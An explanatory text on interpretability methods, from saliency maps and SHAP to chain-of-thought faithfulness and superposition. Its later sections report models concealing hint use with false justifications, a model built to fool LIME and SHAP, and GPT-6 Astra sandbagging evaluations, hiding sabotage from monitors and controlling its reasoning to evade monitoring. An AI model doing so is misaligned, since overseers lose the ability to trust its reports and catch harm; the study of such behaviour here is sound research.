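Here S is the network's score for a class such as "urgent", and x is the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A program computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network, similar to the one used in training, and displays them as a picture called a gradient map or saliency map.

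A gradient map can leave out inputs that matter. The single unit from the start has output max(0, 0.5x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.1). For inputs of 0.8 and 0.6, the output is 0 and small changes to the inputs don't alter it, so both gradients are 0, even though the second input made the output 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) addressed this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one:

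IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

In practice, a program calculates the gradient at perhaps 20 points along the line, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the distance the input moved. In the example, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, the unit is on for the first 31.25% of the line. The first input gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3125 = 0.125, and the second gets 0.6 × (−1.2) × 0.3125 = −0.225. They add up to −0.10, which is the change in output from 0.10 at the baseline to 0.

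Developers also use several variants of the gradient map. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, which gives cleaner maps. Grad-CAM takes the activation grids Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer and weights each by its average gradient αₖ. It then enlarges the resulting coarse map, max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ), to cover the image.

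### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), needs only the ability to run the network. For an X-ray, the program divides the film into patches, greys out random sets of them in perhaps 1,000 copies, and records the score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula, g(z) = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is grey. The weights wⱼ are the attributions, and the program chooses them to minimise

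Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + penalty

where f(z) is the network's score, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the penalty favours formulas with few patches. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same film can give different weights.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, under the name SHAP. The contribution of feature j is

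φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S. In effect, the formula adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the output.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default. The estimate is 0.10 without information about the applicant's missed payments or high debt, 0.30 with only the missed payments, 0.20 with only the high debt, and 0.60 with both. Missed payments add 0.20 if they are included first and 0.40 if they are included second, so their average contribution is 0.30. High debt adds 0.10 if included first and 0.30 if included second, for an average of 0.20. Together, the two contributions account for the full rise of 0.50.

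A network can't run with an input missing, so the program has to fill in a value for any "unknown" fact. The figures above follow if it uses a reference applicant with no missed payments and low debt. Now suppose that half of the reference applicants have missed payments, while all still have low debt:

| Facts known | Risk, reference applicants have no missed payments | Risk, half of them have missed payments |
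|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Missed payments only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High debt only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Contribution of missed payments** | **0.30** | **0.15** |
| **Contribution of high debt** | **0.20** | **0.25** |

The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, but high debt is the larger contribution in the second. A lender that uses SHAP to rank its legally required reasons for refusal therefore has to justify its choice of reference group. SHAP programs have to estimate most values by sampling, since a model with 30 features has more than a billion sets S.

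### Counterfactual explanations

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for the nearest input that gives the desired output. In the method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, it looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where y′ is the desired output and MADₖ measures how much feature k typically varies between people. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

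Which change counts as nearest depends on the scale. The refused borrower in the earlier example could have got the loan either by cutting repayments by €260 or by having no missed payments instead of two. If repayments typically vary by €200 and missed payments by one, the distances are 1.3 and 2, so the program suggests lower repayments. If repayments typically vary by only €100, the first distance becomes 2.6, and the program suggests having no missed payments.

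Images are more difficult because the nearest input that changes a classifier's answer is usually an adversarial example, from which a radiologist learns nothing. Developers can use a second network to restrict the search to realistic images, but they then have to check what that network adds or leaves out.

### Deleting the highlighted parts

In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) recommend explanation methods for certifying engineering systems. But they warn that not every attribution map is a true explanation, and they ask for measures of faithfulness and stability.

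The most direct test is to delete the highlighted part of the input and measure the change in the output. Suppose the network gives a film a score of 0.82. If replacing the shaded area with normal tissue lowers the score to 0.41, and replacing an unshaded area of the same size lowers it only to 0.80, the shading passes the test for that film. It fails if replacing the shaded area hardly changes the score, or if replacing an unshaded area lowers the score just as much.

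A black square is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the square itself, and the score could then fall wherever the assessor puts it. The hospital group's requirement therefore specifies matching tissue from a normal film as the replacement.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this problem by removing the pixels that a method ranked highest in each image, training a new network on the altered images, and measuring how much accuracy fell. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Networks retrained on photographs with 90% of the pixels removed at random still classified more than half of them correctly, which shows how redundant the information in images is. But retraining produces a different network, so the result is better evidence about the method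 in general than about its use on one product.

A faithful map can also fail a deletion test when the image contains repeated information. If a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung in two places and either is enough for a high score, deleting one will barely change the score. An assessor who sees a small change should delete both areas together before rejecting the map.

### Randomising the network

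If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the last layer back to the first, and recalculated the maps at each stage. They also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

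Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's trained weights were replaced. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, did not change, even when no trained weights were left. A map that stays the same in this test cannot help a developer find a fault in the weights.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, so a person comparing the pictures might have thought the explanation was largely unchanged. But the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost nearly all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same rapid drop in similarity. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the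 bird's shape appears regardless of the gradient. An assessor should therefore compare the numbers, including their signs, as well as the pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, until the networks got more than 95% of the training examples right. On a picture of a zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. The maps that failed the tests also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. An edge detector would outline the ribs and heart on any chest film, and a radiologist could easily mistake the outlines for an explanation.

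*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the test, arguing that its results depend on the images. The paper used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation passed because its maps marked the correct object and looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph with one central object, almost any map will cover that object, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

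This weakens the case for banning a method because of its results on ImageNet. The assessor should run the test on the films the product will receive, and include a network whose reasoning is known. The hospital group's requirement uses a copy of the product's network deliberately trained to rely on a corner label, and the method fails if its shading for that copy covers the lungs.

### Repeating the explanation after small changes

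An explanation should normally stay much the same when the input changes in a way that makes no difference to the network. The assessor can add noise typical of the scanner, or shift the film by a few pixels, and then recalculate the shading. If the score moves from 0.82 to 0.81 while the shading moves from the lung to the shoulder, the explanation appears to have failed.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) shows that deliberately chosen, barely visible changes to a photograph can move the area an explanation highlights without changing the classification. Random noise rarely has such a strong effect, so an assessor worried about tampering has to search for the worst change, as with adversarial examples.

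A jump may mean that the network has started to use a different part of the film, rather than that the map is wrong. The assessor can run the deletion test on both versions. If both maps pass, the instability is in the network, which is a more serious finding. Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust* that a method whose output always changes smoothly must give some people wrong advice about how to change a decision. This is because the right advice can switch abruptly near the boundary between two decisions.

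### Comparing methods

The assessor can also explain the same output with several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

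The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations, a and b, have in common among their k most important ones:

feature agreement = |top k of a ∩ top k of b| / k

Agreement between two explanations can be measured as the fraction of their most important features that they share. If two lists of five features share three, the agreement is 0.6. Other measures also require the shared features to have the same rank and sign. Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across tables, text and images. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

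LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be right because they answer different questions. LIME estimates the effect of changes near the input, while SHAP compares the input with a reference group. Disagreement counts as a failure when a team uses two methods to answer the same question, gets different features, and has no deletion test or rerun to show which is correct.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. A supplier could therefore deliver a network on which two methods agree closely without showing that either is faithful.

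### Biased models with innocent explanations

These checks assume that nobody designed the model to defeat them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to design a model that does. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, many of which do not resemble any real person. The researchers trained a detector to tell these inputs from real records. Their model based its prediction only on race when the detector classified an input as real, and on a meaningless feature they had added to the data when it classified the input as artificial.

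One of their tests used 6,172 defendant records from the COMPAS data. LIME ranked race first for a model that openly used race, but ranked the meaningless feature first for the disguised model, even though both models treated real defendants the same way. SHAP was harder to fool, particularly when the researchers tried to make it attribute the decisions to two meaningless features.

An assessor can make this kind of deception harder by testing the model with realistic inputs. Changing only the defendant's race in real records would probably expose the disguised model, because its detector would still classify the altered records as real. The assessor needs access to the model for this test, since a supplier that provides only finished explanations could hide the bias.

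### What the impossibility theorem proves

The most popular methods can also mislead people about models that weren't built to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their developers presented such properties as advantages.

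For example, suppose a model's only input is monthly repayments, and it estimates a risk of 0.10 for the baseline, a borrower with no repayments, and 0.60 for an applicant who repays €640. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.50, however the risk varies between €0 and €640. If the risk rises steadily, cutting repayments to €600 lowers it to about 0.57. If it rises to 0.80 at €500 and then falls steadily, the same cut raises it to about 0.66. The attribution is 0.50 in both cases, so the applicant cannot use it to tell whether lower repayments would reduce the risk.

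The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Under these assumptions, take any two ways in which the output might depend on a feature nearby, and any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between them. Then

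specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest detection rate across all models that have the dependence, and specificity is the lowest rate at which it correctly clears models that don't. A rule that detects reliance on a watermark at least 80% of the time will also wrongly report it about 80% of the time for some model that doesn't rely on the watermark, which is no better than guessing without examining the model.

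This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist within the family, but training might seldom produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network's output changed, then checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

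Each "feature" in the image test was a single pixel, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. Radiologists care about areas, and a map that is unreliable for single pixels could still mark the right part of a lung. The results for tabular data are more worrying for a lender that wants to advise applicants.

The theorem does not cover gradients, which correctly predict the effect of a small enough change. It doesn't affect counterfactual explanations either, because a program checks those by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach more generally: define the question exactly, then run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials detect an effect of size ε, within a distance δ, with probability

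1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For one feature, with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ten trials give a probability above 99%. Ten pixels that change together require roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits specific suspicions, such as a known watermark, better than an open search.

### Markers and hospitals in chest X-rays

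Despite these weaknesses, attribution maps have helped to expose serious faults. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

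The researchers then trained a network to recognise which hospital system a film came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Its maps highlighted the corners of the films, where technicians place metal markers to show the patient's left or right side. A pneumonia network could use the same clues to improve its score without detecting any disease.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a similar problem in networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many developers had collected positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The networks were very accurate on X-rays from the same sources and much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted side markers and the edges of the image as well as the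 lungs. The researchers also trained a second network to alter negative X-rays so that the classifier would label them positive, and it often changed the markers and other text.

Researchers call such clues shortcuts. In both studies, the lower accuracy at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the maps suggested what it was. A developer can then crop out the markers or collect both kinds of film from the same hospitals.

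### Why a clean map does not clear a network

When a map highlights a corner marker, the assessor can cover the marker and run the network again. If the score falls from 0.82 to 0.30, the network relied on the marker for that film, even if the maps for other films look good. Maps cannot clear the network, because that would require showing that it has no such fault on any film.

One reason is that a sample of maps can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one film in 200, an assessor who inspects 100 maps has a 61% chance of seeing none with the fault. Another is that a map does not show how the network uses the evidence, as in Rudin's husky example. For example, portable scanners can change the exposure of a whole film, so a network that relies on exposure might produce shading over the lungs, where a radiologist expects it.

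Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this limit in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added clues to images, trained networks to rely on them, and checked whether explanations would reveal the clues to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially for clues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated a clue that the network did not use. For the hospital group, shading is therefore a good way to investigate a suspicious result from the third hospital, but sensible-looking maps do not justify skipping the test there.

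### Explanations that carry a proof

Some researchers use formal verification to prove that an explanation is correct. A verified explanation of an image's classification is a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees the same classification even when every other pixel changes by up to ε. The explanation is optimal if removing any pixel from the set would break the guarantee.

A program builds the set by checking one pixel at a time. It uses a verifier, a tool that searches for a proof or a counterexample, to test whether the classification stays the same however this pixel and all those already cleared vary. If the verifier finds a proof, the program clears the pixel. If it finds an input that changes the classification, the pixel belongs in the explanation. The order in which the program checks the pixels affects the result, so one image can have several valid explanations.

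The time needed to answer each question can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that optimal explanations are feasible for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative sum. For larger networks, they propose a weaker form of explanation that separates the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from those it could not decide in time. They used it to explain the outputs of a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million weights.

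That network classified handwritten digits, and its developers had trained it to be easier to verify. Each explanation took about 74 minutes to compute, averaged over three images. It contained 457 of the 784 pixels on average, and the verifier had found counterexamples for only 207 of them. The standard method took about four hours per image and found none. An X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, has 64 times as many pixels as a digit. The proof would still be valid if the explanation consisted of the pixels in a corner marker, so a radiologist would have to judge whether those pixels are medically relevant.

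*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) focuses on the most dangerous mistake a network could make. A network that recognises a stop sign might be closest to confusing it with "no passing", but confusing it with a 60 km/h limit would be far worse. The paper's method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between "stop" and "60". It then searches for the largest set of top-ranked pixels for which it can prove that changing them by up to ε would not make "60" score higher than "stop". The researchers tested it on digits, letters, traffic signs and a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The proof applies to one image and assumes that all the other pixels stay the same, so it would not cover a sticker on another part of the sign.

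## Asking a language model for its own reasons

Someone who consults a language model, a neural network that produces text, can ask it for its reasons. Doctors and patients already ask these models medical questions, and many of the models write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer. A clinician can follow that text more easily than a heatmap, but it may be no more faithful to the model's computation.

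### How a model produces its reasoning

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The network passes all the text so far through its layers and gives a probability for every possible next token. After "The raised potassium suggests", for example, it might give "kidney" a probability of 0.6 and "adrenal" 0.1. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. When a model writes out reasoning before its answer, researchers call that text a chain of thought. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so it can influence the answer. But the calculations that produce each token happen inside the layers, and only the chosen token appears in the text.

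Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, from which it learns what explanations usually look like. Text about pneumonia, for instance, tends to mention cough and fever. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn in this way to write a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. If the score is based on the final answer, a chain that leads to the right answer scores well even if it omits what the answer depended on.

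Developers cannot easily score a model's written reasoning for faithfulness because they have no record of its true reasons to compare it with. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how models learn but not what models learn. An explanation that a user requests after the answer is hard to check for the same reason, and it may be what Sheh and Monteath call post-hoc rationalisation.

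### The hint test

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete account of the model's reasons would mention the hint.

disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

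Suppose a hospital tests a language model on 200 past cases of chest pain, adding to each a false note that a colleague suspects a panic attack. If 60 answers change to "panic attack" and the model's stated reasoning mentions the colleague in 24 of them, the disclosure rate is 40%. In the other 36 cases, a doctor would read an argument based on the symptoms and see no sign that the note had affected the answer.

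According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding cues to the prompt in 2023. They found that these cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in the written explanations.

In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas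 para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the models often wrote false justifications instead.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only changed the order of the options and rarely had any effect. The other five changed 10,276 answers. Another language model classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of cases.

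| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning disclosed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

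The two hints that models disclosed least often are also the ones most like what a hospital record contains, such as an earlier conclusion or a senior colleague's opinion. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently disclose hints more often.

These figures depend heavily on the method. Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of disclosure. A second way of judging the same chains raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A purchaser who sets a minimum disclosure rate therefore also has to specify the hints and the judging method.

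The purchaser should also specify whether a disclosure counts if it appears only in the chain of thought. When Young searched for keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A doctor who sees only the final answer may miss a disclosure that the developer could find in the stored chain.

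Zaman and Srivastava argued at a conference in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning without appearing in it. For example, a hint about a blood clot could lead a model to look for signs of one and report them accurately. According to Exame, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, at least for some models. A missing hint therefore doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. But the omission still matters to a hospital that wants to know whether the model defers to colleagues' notes.

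### Results from medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers added a wrong hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", GPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed wrong hints about as often as the others, so disclosure did not make its answers safer.

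The hints were blunt, and models learn to follow instructions, so these rates probably overstate the effect of an ordinary remark in a patient's notes. The researchers also tried a subtler cue, example questions whose correct answer was always option B. It had almost no effect, although similar cues had misled the older models that Turpin and colleagues tested.

Other experiments remove the evidence that a model cites. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on individual reasoning steps and found that the answer changed for about 10% of them.

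Such figures can understate faithfulness because, as in deletion tests on images, the remaining evidence may be enough. A model that uses a fever, a cough and an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia may give the same answer when one of them is missing. The figures can also overstate faithfulness. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times without deleting anything, on average between 73% and 96% of the runs agreed, depending on the model. Some of the changes after a deletion may therefore have been due to chance.

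This matters for the study's most striking result, that deletions changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (39.8% against 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suspect models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. But the difference could also arise because models are less consistent on questions that are difficult for them, or because easy questions contain more clues than a model needs.

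Asking a second model does not establish what caused the first model's answer. Pairs of models in the study agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Even repeated answers from the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts, so the list of reasons can change almost completely while the answer stays the same.

### The case for reading it anyway

A language model's layers can perform only a fixed number of steps for each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. To work out an infusion rate, for example, it might multiply the dose by the patient's weight, reduce the result for poor kidney function, and convert it to millilitres per hour. If the model cannot do all this before writing the first token of its answer, the written steps are part of the calculation. An assessor can check this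 by altering an intermediate figure and seeing whether the final rate changes. Anthropic researchers tried this kind of test on earlier Claude models in 2023, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed having a monitor, usually another language model, read a system's chain of thought for signs that the system intends to misbehave (Korbak, Balesni et al., *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and recommended using other safety methods as well. A monitor can be useful even if the chain omits many influences on the answer, provided that harmful plans usually appear in it. Exame reports that researchers have since found cases in which reading the chain revealed problems that a monitor missed when it saw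 only the system's actions.

Monitoring also works better if models cannot easily control what they write in their chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that researchers gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, mostly below 10%, and were lower on harder tasks and in longer chains. At the time, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

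### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors.

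Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports how often models complied when testers told them to change how they wrote their reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Some successful simulated attacks had no chain of thought, only commands to software tools, so a monitor had no reasoning to read.

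Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with the argument that a model must write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

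A monitor can miss more violations when it reads the chain of thought. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model checked records in which Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, but Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or the reason for the difference. OpenAI had temporarily required the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models, and the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

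Researchers disagree about how long such text will remain useful. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more calculation between written tokens (Fortune, 2026). The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than that other companies would copy the design and extend it until no reasoning was readable. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Both men had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which warned that monitorability might be fragile. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very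 likely no longer serve its present purpose in a year.

Cost also discourages companies from keeping the reasoning long. Inc. Russia noted in a November report on a later OpenAI study that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which becomes expensive over millions of requests. The study also found that models with more control over their chains were not always better at evading monitors, so the rise from 16.1% to 60.9% is only an indirect sign of risk.

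OpenAI now treats alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, as its main protection against harmful behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It monitors a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and its use of software tools, but says it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It is investigating one such method, activation monitoring, which reads the network's internal activity directly.

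### What an assessor can infer

Written reasons are most useful when someone can check their claims without trusting the model. In one experiment, Afolabi and colleagues required every reasoning step to include an exact quotation from the case. One case describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Suppose a model suggests Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder, and quotes "silver hair". A doctor can confirm that the words are in the record and look up whether silver hair is a sign of the syndrome. If it is, the doctor has a good reason to consider that diagnosis, whatever led the model to suggest it.

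When a language model lists a symptom among its reasons, a doctor cannot infer that the symptom caused the answer. Bolla and colleagues describe a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini concluded that she probably had a low level of parathyroid hormone, and cited her facial features and heart defect among its reasons. The answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the small jaw and cleft palate from the description, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. The facial features were therefore not necessary for the answer, although the model had listed them first. The test doesn't prove that the model ignored them, because the heart defect may have been sufficient on its own.

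A lender that uses a language model to refuse a loan cannot assume that the model's stated reasons are the ones "actually applied", as European law requires them to be. An assessor should investigate a chain of thought that mentions a forbidden factor or a plan to avoid a check, but a chain of thought that mentions neither does not rule out either.

To find out whether a factor matters, the assessor has to change it and run each version of the case several times, because answers vary by chance. In the chest pain example, suppose the model answers "panic attack" in 18 of 20 runs with the colleague's note and in 3 of 20 without it. The hospital then knows that the note strongly affects the answer in that case, even if none of the 40 explanations mentions it.

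## Examining a network's internal workings

Rerunning the chest pain case with and without the colleague's note shows that the note affects the answer, but not how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how by studying a network's internal representations and computations. If they have the network's weights, they can record the output of every unit while the network processes an input. They can also change any of those values partway through and let the network finish the calculation, but working out what the values mean is harder.

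### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

An obvious first step is to study one unit at a time and collect the inputs that activate it most. Some units are simple. Barez and colleagues recount that in the mid-2010s researchers found edge detectors in the early layers of image networks, and units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Other units respond to unrelated things. A well-known unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

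The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units. In this field, a feature is a pattern of activity that represents something a person can name. Features can share units as long as few of them are present at once.

Suppose a network has to record three facts about a patient with only two units, of a kind that can also output negative numbers. It can give each fact its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

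fracture = (1, 0)

pregnancy = (−0.5, 0.87)

penicillin allergy = (−0.5, −0.87)

For a patient who is pregnant and has neither of the other conditions, the two units hold −0.5 and 0.87. To read out a fact, a later layer multiplies these values by that fact's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. This gives 1 for pregnancy and 0 for the other two, so the network has lost no information. But the first unit holds −0.5 for both a pregnant patient and an allergic one, so someone watching only that unit cannot say what it stands for.

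The arrangement fails when more than one fact is true of the same patient. For a pregnant patient with a fracture, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for each of the two facts is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three facts are true, the values cancel to zero. But if each fact applies to 1% of patients, independently of the others, this happens in only about three patients in 10,000. A real layer may have thousands of units, so it can have a very large number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

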